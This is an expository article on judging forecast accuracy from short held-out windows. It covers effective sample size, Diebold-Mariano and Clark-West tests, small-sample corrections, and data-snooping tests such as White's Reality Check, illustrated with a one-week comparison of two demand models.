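Suppose normal errors have a correlation of $\rho$ from one day to the next, $\rho^2$ over two days, $\rho^3$ over three and so on. The correlations between their squares are then $\rho^2$, $\rho^4$, $\rho^6$ and so on. Adding these up shows that, in a long series, $n$ errors determine the mean squared error about as precisely as

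$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-\rho^2}{1+\rho^2}$$

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With $\rho = 0.7$, seven days are worth about 2.4. The formula is an approximation for long series, and the exact calculation for seven days gives 2.9. With three independent errors, the 95% range for RMSE/$\sigma$ is 0.27 to 1.77, so B's RMSE of 4.00 would fit a true value anywhere from 2.3 to 14.9.

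climpred's *effective sample size*, a documentation page for a package that checks climate forecasts, gives a more general version for the correlation between two series, with the product of their autocorrelations in place of $\rho^2$. A better-known formula, which *Accounting for Autocorrelation* explains, uses $(1-\rho)/(1+\rho)$ and would give only 1.2 days. It applies to the average of the errors themselves, which matters for measuring bias, and is too severe for RMSE. Bretherton, Widmann and colleagues (1999), in *The Effective Number of Spatial Degrees of Freedom of a Time-Varying Field*, apply similar reasoning to maps. They find the chi-square distribution that matches the mean and variance of a map's total squared anomaly, and its degrees of freedom indicate how many patterns vary independently.

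The forecaster can't reliably estimate $\rho$ from the held-out week. Even if the true correlation is zero, an estimate from seven errors has a standard deviation of nearly 0.4. Errors from earlier backtests of the same model are a better source.

Forecasts for several days ahead have correlated errors even when the model is perfect, because their horizons overlap. In a random walk, two seven-day-ahead errors from successive evenings share six of their seven daily shocks. A year of daily origins gives 358 such errors, but they estimate RMSE only about as precisely as 76 independent errors would. Weekly origins give 52 errors that share no shocks, so forecasting every day instead of every week makes the test about 1.5 times as informative but requires seven times as many forecasts.

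The same limit applies to more frequent data. A week of hourly data contains 168 errors, but if successive errors have a correlation of 0.95, the formula gives the equivalent of only about nine independent errors. In day-ahead electricity markets, forecasters predict all 24 prices for the next day at once from the same information. Lago and colleagues therefore recommend either testing each hour of the day separately or combining the 24 errors into a single loss per day. Both methods leave seven observations per test in a one-week comparison.

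A firm with many products or customers faces a similar problem. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares forecasting methods on data from an online marketplace. No method was significantly better than the baseline on 126 errors in forecasting the market total, but nearly every difference was significant at the 0.01% level on tens of thousands of errors for individual buyers. However, the buyers' errors came from the same months, and one shock to demand could affect thousands of buyers. As a check, the study averaged the differences across buyers and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. Likewise, a test on 1,000 products over one week compares the models across products in that week, but it covers only one week of shared events.

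### A week unlike other weeks

Even a perfectly measured RMSE for one week may be a poor estimate of the model's RMSE over the rest of the year. Suppose a model's mean squared error is 16 in 46 ordinary weeks and 100 in the six weeks around public holidays. Its RMSE is 5.1 over the year but about 4.0 in an ordinary week. Recording sales every minute would make the estimate of 4.0 more precise but would not bring it closer to 5.1.

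Lago and colleagues found this problem throughout research on electricity prices. They cite eight studies with one-week tests, which leave out holidays and other special days. They cite another 20 that use four weeks, typically one from each season. One study tested its neural network on a single day.

Testing on four weeks, one from each season, has drawn three objections. Researchers can easily pick weeks that suit the new method. Even weeks chosen at random may not represent their seasons, since one winter week can be windy and sunny and the next neither, which changes how much renewable power is available. And four weeks will probably miss rare situations that strongly affect prices, such as several power plants being under maintenance at once.

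The invented holiday example supports the last two objections. A test on four weeks drawn at random would miss all six difficult weeks 60% of the time. It would then understate the year's RMSE by about a fifth, and no one could tell from the test results.

Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least one year, and their own benchmark uses two. A year includes every season and public holiday, but only once each, so it gives a reasonable estimate of the average error over a year but a poor estimate of the error at Christmas.

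### One extreme period

A longer test is also more likely to include an extreme event, which can distort the comparison in either direction. Ashley describes two models of US wheat consumption tested on 16 quarters. One model's mean squared error was 19% lower than the other's. This difference appeared significant, at a level between 0.3% and 3%, because the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.99. A plot showed that both models had made large errors in the same quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and the significance level rose to between 3% and 14%.

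An extreme event can also hide a real difference, as Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove for the Diebold–Mariano test. Suppose that on one of $T$ days the difference between two models' losses is a huge number $D$, and that it is negligible on the others. The average difference is $D/T$ and its standard deviation across days is about $D/\sqrt{T}$. The test statistic is then

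$$\sqrt{T}\,\frac{D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}} = 1 ,$$

however large $D$ is. Significance at 5% requires about 2, so the test finds nothing, even if one model was also slightly better on every ordinary day.

Iacone and colleagues found that professional forecasters' estimates of US GDP growth were significantly more accurate than a naive benchmark when the comparison left out the COVID-19 period, but not when it included it. They advise leaving such short episodes out of the pooled comparison and examining them with other tests.

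Dropping crisis days is sensible if the question is which model is better in normal times. But forecasts often matter most in a crisis, so a firm that drops those days should report the forecast errors for them separately.

### When a short recent window is better

A long test may be a poor guide to future errors if the process has changed. Harkin and Liu (2024), in *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*, tested a range of models on Irish prices in 11 successive quarters from January 2020 to September 2022, as gas prices soared. The best model in each quarter had an RMSE of between 7 and 19 in 2020 and between 47 and 55 in 2022. A test on the whole of 2020 would have met the one-year rule and given an RMSE of about 12, roughly a quarter of the error two years later. The RMSE for the last quarter of 2021 was 39, a much better guide to the 2022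 errors.

The ranking changed too. A method based on decision trees was best in four of the first five quarters, and a very simple linear network was best in four of the last six. The longest training period was best in four of the first five quarters but only one of the last six, which suggests that old data had become less useful. The evidence on the models is weaker than it looks, because Harkin and Liu selected the input variables by how well a linear regression forecast prices in 2022, which may have favored linear models in the later quarters.

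A short, recent test window is better when the process has changed by more than the uncertainty from using fewer days. With 28 independent errors, chance can move the RMSE by about 26% either way. If a new competitor has doubled the firm's forecast errors, four weeks of data from after its arrival will give a better estimate than a year of data mostly from before. If the errors have grown by only 10%, the longer test is more accurate, and four weeks of data would be too little to detect the growth reliably.

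A short sales history limits the length of the test. If a product launched ten weeks ago, holding out four weeks leaves six to train the first model. The firm can test on those four weeks, treat its choice of model as provisional, and repeat the comparison as sales accumulate. It can also test the models on the first ten weeks of older products' sales to see how well they forecast after a launch.

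If there is enough history, many short windows are a good compromise. The firm could forecast every fourth week of the past year using only the data available at the time, which is a rolling-origin evaluation with gaps. This gives 13 windows and 91 daily errors, which narrows the 95% range for RMSE/$\sigma$ to 0.85 to 1.14 if the errors are independent. Thirteen weeks drawn at random would miss all six difficult weeks in the holiday example 16% of the time, compared with 60% for four weeks. If computing time allows, testing on all 52 weeks removes the risk of missing them.

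Separate windows also show changes that a pooled RMSE would hide, such as when the errors of the best Irish models grew and when the ranking changed. If those models' squared errors were pooled over all 11 quarters, the three quarters of 2022 would contribute 64% of the total and the whole of 2020 only 5%, so the pooled figure would mostly describe 2022. Harkin and Liu still used three-month windows because they consider a week, or even several weeks, too short to judge a model. In a series of weekly windows, each RMSE is as noisy as the firm's 4.00, so a forecaster should look for a shift that lasts several windows before concluding that one model has overtaken another.

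## Testing whether a difference in RMSE is more than chance

Model B had the lower RMSE in the held-out week, but two equally accurate models will almost never have exactly the same RMSE over seven days. Diebold asks whether such a winner is "truly superior or merely lucky". The standard way to check is the *Diebold–Mariano test*, which he and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It compares the average difference between two models' losses with how much the difference varies from day to day.

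### The test on the firm's week

The test starts from the *loss differential*, the difference between the two models' losses on the same date. When the loss is squared error, this is A's squared error minus B's, so it is positive on days when B was more accurate.

| Day | A's squared error | B's squared error | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| Tuesday | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| Wednesday | 4 | 16 | −12 |
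| Thursday | 4 | 16 | −12 |
| Friday | 9 | 16 | −7 |
| Saturday | 100 | 16 | 84 |
| Sunday | 25 | 16 | 9 |

The mean differential is 5.43, which is the gap between the two mean squared errors, 21.43 and 16.00. The differentials have a standard deviation of 35.5, and dividing this by $\sqrt{7}$ gives the standard error of their mean, 13.4. The test statistic is the ratio

$$\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{5.43}{13.4} = 0.40 .$$

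If the models were equally accurate and the differentials were independent and normal, this statistic would follow a t distribution with $n-1 = 6$ degrees of freedom. It would then be at least 0.40 away from zero in about 70% of weeks, so the p-value is about 0.70. Significance at the 5% level requires a statistic at least 2.45 away from zero, so B's lead is not distinguishable from chance.

The 95% confidence interval for the true difference in mean squared error runs from −27 to 38. The lower end is hard to believe because it requires B's true mean squared error to be at least 27, but B missed by exactly 4 units every day. The interval relies on normal theory, which fits poorly when one Saturday dominates the data.

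The proof by Iacone and colleagues about a single extreme day also applies here. If A had missed Saturday by 100 units instead of 10, the statistic would have risen only to 0.99. Without Saturday, the statistic is −2.23 (p = 0.08), in favour of A.

The firm can run the same test against the seasonal naive forecast.

| Comparison | Mean differential | Standard error | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
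| A minus B | 5.43 | 13.4 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Seasonal naive minus A | 12.86 | 3.9 | 3.33 | 0.02 |
| Seasonal naive minus B | 18.29 | 15.3 | 1.20 | 0.28 |

A is significantly better than the benchmark and B is not, although B beat the benchmark by more. A's error was never larger than the benchmark's, so its advantage was steady, while B did worse than the benchmark on three days and gained most of its lead on Saturday. These results do not establish that A is better than B, and neither does the direct comparison in the first row.

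The test works with any loss. With absolute errors, the statistic for A minus B is −0.25, with a p-value of 0.81, so A's lower MAE could easily be luck too. Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, notes that Diebold and Mariano also proposed simpler tests for cases with only a few errors. One is the sign test, which counts the days on which each model was closer. A was closer on five days out of seven, and seven tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 45% of the time. With only seven days, the result is significant at the 5% level only if one model is closer on all of them.

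### What the test assumes

The forecasts can come from any source, including surveys, expert judgement and commercial models whose workings are secret. Diebold requires only that the loss differential be stationary, meaning that its mean and variance stay constant and the correlation between its values on two dates depends only on how far apart the dates are. He concedes that this is never exactly true. But disturbances that raise both models' losses equally cancel out of the differential, so it can be stationary even when the losses are not. He advises plotting the differential to check for trends and breaks.

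The firm's differentials average −11 from Monday to Friday and 46.5 over the weekend, which suggests the mean may depend on the day. The test is equivalent to regressing the differential on a constant, so the firm could add a weekend variable and test whether the ranking changes on weekends. It would need data from many more weekends than the one in the held-out week.

The test also has little power with only a week of forecasts. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated pairs of independent one-period-ahead forecasts with normal errors. With eight forecasts and a 10% significance level, the test wrongly found a difference between equally accurate models in only 8.5% of cases. But when one model's mean squared error was 12 times the other's, making its RMSE about 3.5 times as high, the test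 detected the difference only 71% of the time, though most users would notice a gap that large without a test.

### Forecasts several days ahead

Forecasts for several days ahead overlap, so their errors are correlated and the simple standard error is wrong. With good forecasts $h$ periods ahead, the correlation should disappear after $h-1$ periods. Diebold and Mariano therefore estimated the variance of the mean differential as

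$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j\right),$$

where $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differentials and $\hat\gamma_j$ is the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart, both calculated with a divisor of $n$.

This estimate tends to be too small in short tests. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed multiplying the statistic by

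$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{(n-h)(n-h+1)}}{n}$$

and using the t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom instead of the normal distribution. For one-day-ahead forecasts, the result is the ordinary t statistic calculated above. The uncorrected version for the firm's week is 0.44.

The correction matters much more at longer horizons. Suppose the same seven differentials had come from forecasts made $h$ days ahead on seven successive evenings.

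| Days ahead | Uncorrected statistic | Correction factor | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 3.41 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 7 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

At six days ahead, B would be significantly better under the uncorrected test, because the estimated variance is almost zero. At seven days ahead, it is exactly zero. The sum then includes every covariance in the sample, and these always cancel out because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The correction factor is also zero whenever $n = h$, so this method cannot test seven overlapping seven-day-ahead forecasts.

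A single path of forecasts for the whole week doesn't suit the test either. Its seven errors have seven different horizons, so the differentials are unlikely to be stationary. The firm would do better to forecast many separate weeks, add up each model's squared errors within each week, and treat each week's difference between the models' totals as one observation.

The variance estimate can even be negative, in which case the test statistic can't be calculated. In simulations by Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, this happened in 37% to 42% of cases with eight forecasts six periods ahead, 12% to 22% with 16 forecasts, and less than 2% with 64. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any difference significant. Under that rule, equally accurate forecasts differed significantly at the 10% level in up to 47% of cases. Treating a negative estimate as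 a non-significant result reduced that maximum to about 16%.

These false alarms occur because the original test treats the estimated variance as exact, although a short test period gives only a rough estimate. Coroneo and Iacone (2015), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples*, propose two alternatives that use positive variance estimates and raise the critical value to allow for this uncertainty.

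The *fixed-b* method gives less weight to covariances between more distant dates. Its critical value depends on $b$, the range of the covariances it includes divided by the number of forecasts. With 40 forecasts and a range of six periods, the 5% critical value is 2.41 instead of 1.96. The *fixed-m* method breaks the series of differentials into waves of different lengths, estimates the variance from the $m$ longest, and uses a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts and $m=3$, the 5% critical value is 2.45, the same as for a t-test on seven independent differentials.

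The table shows how often each test found a difference at the 5% level between equally accurate forecasts.

| Periods ahead | Original, 120 forecasts | Original, 40 forecasts | Fixed-b, 40 forecasts | Fixed-m, 40 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 8.6% | 19.6% | 4.9% | 4.3% |

Coroneo and Iacone then re-examined the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of US economic forecasts. They concluded that part of its advantage over a no-change forecast was spurious, especially in the most recent decade.

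These methods detect fewer real differences. In the example with eight forecasts one period ahead and a twelvefold difference in mean squared error, the fixed-m test detected the difference in 56% of cases with $m=2$ and 36% with $m=1$, compared with 71% for the corrected original. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse therefore recommend the corrected original for one-period-ahead forecasts and the fixed-m test for longer horizons.

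No version of the test is reliable when differentials stay high or low for long periods. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2021), Coroneo and Iacone simulated 50 differentials and applied the fixed-m test with $m=3$. When successive differentials were independent, the test found a difference in 5% of cases if the forecasts were equally accurate and in every case if one was better. When the correlation from one period to the next was 0.9, it found a difference in 25% and 38% of cases respectively, so a significant result was weak evidence that one forecast was better. They warn that comparisons with naive benchmarks are especially prone to this problem. For example, a benchmark that always forecasts 2% inflation will be too low for as long as inflation stays above 2%.

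### When one model contains the other

Suppose the firm adds temperature to a model that already uses past demand. The smaller model is *nested* in the larger one, because setting the temperature coefficient to zero turns the larger model into the smaller. If temperature has no effect on demand, the true coefficient is zero and the two models are identical. But the estimated coefficient will not be exactly zero, which adds noise to the larger model's forecasts and should make its RMSE slightly higher.

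Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. Let $\hat y_1$ and $\hat y_2$ be the smaller and larger models' forecasts for the same day, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ their errors. Then

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = 2e_1(\hat y_2 - \hat y_1) - (\hat y_2 - \hat y_1)^2 .$$

If the extra variable is useless, the first term on the right averages about zero. The second term is never positive, so it pulls the average differential below zero. The *Clark–West test* removes the second term by adding the squared difference between the forecasts back to each day's differential. The test then checks whether the average of the adjusted values is above zero, with a critical value of 1.645 at the 5% level.

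In 48 sets of simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts, the unadjusted test at the 10% level typically found an improvement in less than 1% of cases when the extra variables were useless. With the adjustment, the figure was about 8%, close to the intended 10%. Because the unadjusted test finds improvements so rarely, it will also miss many real ones.

The adjustment also changes what the test measures. Suppose the smaller model forecasts 100 units, the larger one forecasts 104, and demand is 101. The smaller model's error is 1 unit and the larger model's is 3, so the ordinary differential is $1 - 9 = -8$. Adding back $4^2 = 16$ raises the differential to 8, which favours the larger model because its forecast moved in the right direction, though too far. The Clark–West test therefore checks whether temperature contains useful information about demand. A firm could get a significant result and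 still forecast better without temperature, because it has to estimate temperature's coefficient from limited data.

A firm choosing which model to run should compare the models' actual errors, including estimation noise. Clark and West note that the usual critical values are appropriate when the test period is very short compared with the training period, so they are nearly right for a single held-out week after a year of training data. They are much less reliable when the test covers a large share of the data.

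### Should the comparison use held-out data at all?

Diebold complains that many economists use his test to compare models rather than forecasts. He prefers full-sample methods for comparing models. For two nested linear models with normal errors, for example, the classical F test uses every observation and is the most powerful test available.

For more general comparisons he recommends information criteria. For linear models with normal errors, $k$ coefficients and $T$ observations, two common criteria are equivalent to

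$$\text{AIC: } e^{2k/T}\times\text{MSE}, \qquad \text{SIC: } T^{k/T}\times\text{MSE} .$$

With 365 days of data, a model with ten coefficients scores better than a model with two under the Akaike criterion (AIC) only if its mean squared error on the data used to fit it is at least 4.3% lower. Under the Schwarz criterion (SIC), the error has to be at least 12.1% lower.

In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann defend held-out data as a protection against false successes from searching through many models. They simulated 50 observations that no predictor could explain, then tried every model that used a given number of predictors from a pool. With a pool of 25 predictors, there was a more than 70% chance that at least one model would beat the true one by a "significant" margin on the data used to fit it. False successes were much rarer on new data. With four predictors per model,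 the search had to cover 4,845 models before the chance of a false success reached 5%.

This is because estimating $k$ useless coefficients lowers the sum of squared errors on the fitted data by about $k$ times the error variance, and raises it on new data by about the same amount. The AIC penalty comes from this total gap of $2k$ error variances. But AIC would not have prevented the false successes in this experiment, because for four predictors it requires an improvement of about 8 error variances, less than the 9.49 that Hansen and Timmermann's significance threshold already required.

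Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge limits to this protection. The Clark–West adjustment weakens it by compensating larger models for their estimation noise. Researchers can also try different start dates for the held-out period and report the most favourable result, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to more than 20%. Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting results for both the fitted and the held-out data, since a model that does well only on the held-out data was probably lucky.

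The two sides disagree less than it seems. Diebold accepts that backtests can show when and why one model forecast better, such as during recessions, if they use the data vintages available at the time. Hansen and Timmermann accept that a held-out test is a weak way to test whether a coefficient is zero. The firm's question is about forecasts rather than a coefficient. It also could not calculate an information criterion for B if it bought B from a supplier that keeps the model secret.

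### Choosing a model and claiming that it is better

By the early 2000s, forecasting journals expected a significance test with almost every comparison. Kunst objects that forecasters have to choose a model, and the test often finds no significant difference, which leaves the choice unmade. He also considers the test's null hypothesis implausible, because two different models will almost never have exactly the same expected loss. In one of his simulations, which compared ten one-step-ahead forecasts from each of two simple models, the test found no significant difference about 90% of the time, averaged over a wide range of processes.

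Forecasters often keep the simpler model unless the other is significantly better. Kunst regards this as a double check, because errors on new data already penalise unnecessary complexity. But his own results are mixed. In the same set of simulations, adding the test generally made forecasts more accurate than choosing the model with the lowest squared error, because the default model happened to be robust.

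Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, simulated series of 50 to 200 values, compared a simpler and a more complex model on the second half of each series, and used the chosen model to forecast the next value. With 50 values, a carefully calibrated test improved the forecasts when the simpler model was correct or nearly correct, but worsened them when that model was clearly wrong. With 100 values, the test helped in fewer cases.

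Another simulation design imitated the growth of US output. With 100 values, the rule with the test gave the better forecast in 123 of 1,000 simulations and the rule without it in 122. In the rest, both rules chose the same model. With 200 values, the counts were 106 with the test and 118 without it. In a third design, where both models were usually wrong, the test often improved forecasts with 100 values. The test mainly increases the preference for the simpler model, so it helps when that model forecasts better.

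Infectious disease researchers usually compare forecast errors without a formal test. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, consider such a comparison useful for choosing a model if the forecasts are truly prospective and no other comparison is made. They recommend a formal test for stating definitively that one model is better. Making only one comparison is important because the lowest of many RMSEs is likely to be low partly by luck. The Diebold–Mariano test does not account for this, but other tests do.

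If A and B cost the same to run and squared error reflects the harm that errors cause, the p-value of 0.70 gives the firm no reason to prefer A. A firm that had no initial preference and took the t distribution literally would put the probability that B has the lower expected squared error at about 65%. This is weak evidence, but it makes choosing B better than choosing at random. If absolute error is the right measure, the same calculation gives a probability of about 60% that A is better.

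If B is expensive to install, the firm should weigh the likely saving against the cost. It could also run both models for a few more months before deciding, which costs little if A is already in place.

Claiming that B is more accurate than A requires stronger evidence than choosing to use B, because other people may rely on the claim in other weeks and for other decisions. The results from the firm's test week don't support that claim. They also don't show that the two models are equally accurate, because the confidence interval includes differences larger than B's entire mean squared error.

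## When models are tuned or chosen on the held-out days

The p-value for models A and B is valid only if the firm fixed both models and the test week before it saw that week's demand. Forecasters break this condition if they tune a model's settings on the held-out days, or if they try many models on those days and report only the best. They also break it if they tune their own model thoroughly but leave competing models at their default settings, or if they choose the test window or dataset after seeing which one gives the result they wanted.

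### Why the lowest RMSE is too low

Suppose a firm tries ten equally good models, each with a true RMSE of $\sigma$. Assume their errors are normal and independent across days and models. Over seven days, some of the measured RMSEs will fall well below $\sigma$ by luck, and the model with the lowest RMSE wins only because it was the luckiest that week.

The lowest RMSE is above a given value only if all ten are. If each model has probability $F$ of falling below that value, the probability that all ten stay above it is $(1-F)^{10}$, which equals one half when $F$ is 0.067. The median of the lowest RMSE is therefore a value that a single model would fall below only 6.7% of the time. For seven days that value is 0.59σ, compared with a median of 0.95σ for one model. If the true RMSE is 5 units, the firm will typically see a lowest RMSE of about 2.9 and then have errors of about 5 when it uses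 the model.

The table gives the median of the lowest RMSE as a multiple of $\sigma$.

| Days | 1 model | 2 models | 10 models | 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 28 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| 91 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| 365 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

This is an extreme case, because real models that forecast the same days tend to make similar errors, which limits how far one can get ahead by luck. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.9, the lowest RMSE over seven days has a median of roughly 0.8σ.

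The bias affects the winner's score more than the choice of winner. If one of the ten models really is better than the rest, it is still the most likely to have the lowest RMSE, and a firm with no other evidence should choose the model that scores lowest. But the firm should expect larger errors in use than in the test. If it picked model B because B scored better than A, even B's 4.00 is probably a little too low as a forecast of B's future RMSE.

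### Tuning on the held-out days

Tuning has the same effect, because each setting the forecaster tries amounts to another model. Suppose the firm notices that model A's Saturday forecast was 10 units too low and adds a setting that raises every Saturday forecast by 10. When A is rescored on the same week, its RMSE falls from 4.63 to 2.67, below B's 4.00.

If A's Saturday error was due to chance, the change will add 100 to the expected squared error of every later Saturday, which would raise a true RMSE of 4.63 to 5.98. If A really does forecast Saturdays too low, the change will help. The held-out week contains only one Saturday, which isn't enough to tell which case is true. The firm should instead use the earlier Saturdays in its validation data to choose the adjustment, then score the adjusted model once on the held-out week.

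Tuning or choosing models on the held-out days is a bigger problem when the window is short. Fitting one useless coefficient to $n$ held-out days by least squares lowers the expected mean squared error on those days by a fraction of about $1/n$, which is 14% for a week and 0.3% for a year.

Tuning on earlier data removes the bias, but the result still depends on how the forecaster uses those data. In *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026) predicted an icebreaker's fuel use from speed, loading and weather. They tuned XGBoost, a decision-tree method, with three validation schemes, using the same training data, inputs and held-out period for each.

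| Validation scheme used for tuning | RMSE on the held-out period (litres per hour) |
|---|---|
| Training on earlier data only, with a growing window | 90 |
| Three separate blocks, each with its own training and validation data | 132 |
| Five unbroken blocks, training on data from both before and after | 161 |

The scheme that most resembled real use gave the best result. This is encouraging, but the result comes from one ship and one held-out period. The choice of scheme made no difference for ridge regression, a simple linear method, because all three schemes selected the same setting.

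These results also show how a forecaster could tune on the held-out days without noticing. Someone who ran all three schemes and reported only the 90 would have used the held-out days to choose the scheme, even though each search used only earlier data.

### A simulation where the truth is known

With real data, nobody knows whether a model won through skill or chance. Gogas therefore simulated data with known properties, using four designs and 100 datasets for each, and ran them through the 4Cast Lab application. Each dataset had 300 monthly values of a target and five predictors. The application trained ten models to forecast one month ahead, and the last 60 months were the held-out window.

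In two designs the target was a random walk, so no model could truly beat a forecast that repeats the last value. The predictors were unrelated to the target, and in one of these designs they were random walks too. In the other two, one predictor helped forecast the monthly change in the target, explaining 5% of the variance of that change in the weak-signal design and 30% in the strong-signal design.

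The table shows how often each rule declared a forecasting success. In the random-walk columns, every success is false.

| Rule | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R² of at least 0.5 | 92% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Best of ten on the held-out window beats the random-walk forecast | 32% | 32% | 49% | 87% |
| Model chosen by cross-validation beats it | 25% | 21% | 41% | 81% |
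| Same, and the Diebold–Mariano test is significant at 5% | 0% | 1% | 5% | 36% |

R² was useless as evidence of forecasting skill. It compares a model with a constant forecast, and a random walk moves so far from its average that any forecast close to the last value gets a high R². The chosen models had a median R² of 0.84 on the random walks.

Choosing the model on the held-out window produced a false success in about a third of the random-walk datasets. Choosing it by cross-validation on earlier data lowered this to between a fifth and a quarter. The improvement is modest, and with 100 datasets per design, each rate has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Even a properly chosen model can do well by chance over 60 months. Adding the Diebold–Mariano test removed nearly all the false successes.

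The test also rejected most of the real signals, confirming the strong one in only 36% of datasets and the weak one in 5%. A firm that follows this rule will rarely adopt a useless model, but it will often fail to confirm a useful one. Gogas therefore reads a negative result as "not shown on this sample".

The Clark–West test detected the strong signal 85% of the time. But it also gave a false positive in 7% of the datasets with unrelated predictors and 13% of those with random-walk predictors, so Gogas uses it only as supporting evidence.

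### US unemployment and other real series

Gogas also forecast the monthly US unemployment rate one, three, six and twelve months ahead. Gogas tuned and chose the models on data from 1948 to early 2010, then forecast from each month between April 2010 and August 2025. The jump in unemployment from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020 dominated the errors.

The models chosen by cross-validation were linear at every horizon, and their RMSEs were 9% to 35% higher than the random-walk forecast's. Twelve months ahead, however, gradient boosting, a tree-based method, had an RMSE of 1.61 percentage points, compared with 2.00 for the random-walk forecast. A forecaster who had compared all ten models on the held-out window could have reported a 19% improvement.

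The application reported that no model had beaten the benchmark. A test that allowed for the search over ten models gave a p-value of 0.12 for the twelve-month forecasts. That conclusion could be too cautious, since tree-based models from another software library also beat the random-walk forecast at twelve months, by 8% to 10%. But those models were tested on the same months, with the same shock, so their results are not independent confirmation. Gogas treats the advantage of tree-based methods as a hypothesis to test on new data.

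On 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, how the model was chosen mattered most at long horizons. The table shows the share of series on which a model beat the benchmark, usually the random-walk forecast.

| Months ahead | Best of ten on the held-out window | Chosen by cross-validation | Chosen by cross-validation and significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 69% | 44% |
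| 3 | 83% | 69% | 47% |
| 6 | 85% | 61% | 39% |
| 12 | 68% | 36% | 8% |

A forecaster who chose the best model on the held-out window would claim success at twelve months on about two thirds of the series, while a model chosen in advance succeeded on about one third. Luck may not explain all of this difference between the first two columns of results, because on some series the best model may have been truly better than the one that cross-validation chose.

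### Tests that allow for the search

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, compares data snooping to a newsletter fraud. The sender tells half of a large group that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then writes again only to those who received the correct prediction. If the sender starts with 1,024 people, one will have received ten correct predictions after ten weeks. That person can't tell whether the sender's record reflects skill without knowing about the other 1,023.

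A simple correction is to require a lower p-value when there are more comparisons. If ten useless models each have a 5% chance of appearing significantly better than the benchmark, and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. The *Holm procedure* compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Model A's p-value against the seasonal naive forecast was 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.025 for two models but would have been above the threshold of 0.005 if A had been the best of ten.

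This correction is stricter than necessary when the models resemble one another, since ten near-copies have little more chance of a lucky result than one model. White's *Reality Check* takes the resemblance into account. Its null hypothesis is that even the best of the models has no lower expected loss than the benchmark. For each model $k$, let $\bar d_k$ be the benchmark's average loss minus the model's over $n$ days. The test statistic is the largest advantage,

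$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k .$$

To find out how large $V$ could be by luck, the test repeatedly draws days at random from the held-out window, with replacement. It draws them in runs of consecutive days, so that correlation over time survives, and uses the same days for every model, so that the models still err together. From each resample it calculates

$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_k^{\,*} - \bar d_k),$$

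where $\bar d_k^{\,*}$ is model $k$'s average advantage on the resampled days. Subtracting $\bar d_k$ removes any advantage that the model had in the original data. The p-value is the share of resamples in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$.

The Reality Check can lose power when the search includes poor models. A poor model with highly variable errors often produces the largest $V^*$, which raises the threshold for the good models. In Gogas's simulation, the test found no success in any of the 400 datasets, including those with a strong signal.

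Peter Hansen's *test of superior predictive ability*, or SPA test, has the same null hypothesis but divides each model's average advantage by its standard error, so erratic models no longer dominate the result. It also gives less weight to models that are clearly worse than the benchmark. In the simulation, it detected the strong signal in 43% of datasets and produced a false success on 1% to 5% of the random walks. It was the most powerful of the rules that kept false successes at or below 5%.

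The *Model Confidence Set* identifies which models could be the best, without needing a benchmark. The procedure tests whether all the models have equal expected loss. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the worst model and tests the rest, repeating until it can no longer reject equality. A 90% set should contain the best model at least 90% of the time. About four or five of the ten models typically remained on the M4 series, while all ten remained for US unemployment.

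All these corrections require the forecaster to count every model tried, including those abandoned early. White points out that accounting for other people's searches would require their results too. The corrections also cannot make a one-week test reliable, because resampling from seven days gives only a rough estimate of how much the results could vary by chance.

### When one model gets more tuning

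Suppose the firm tries 50 settings for model A on its validation data and runs model B with the supplier's defaults. Tuning doesn't bias either score on the held-out week, because the firm used earlier data for the search. But only A was tuned, so the comparison doesn't show that A's method is better. It still answers the firm's question if the firm will never tune B.

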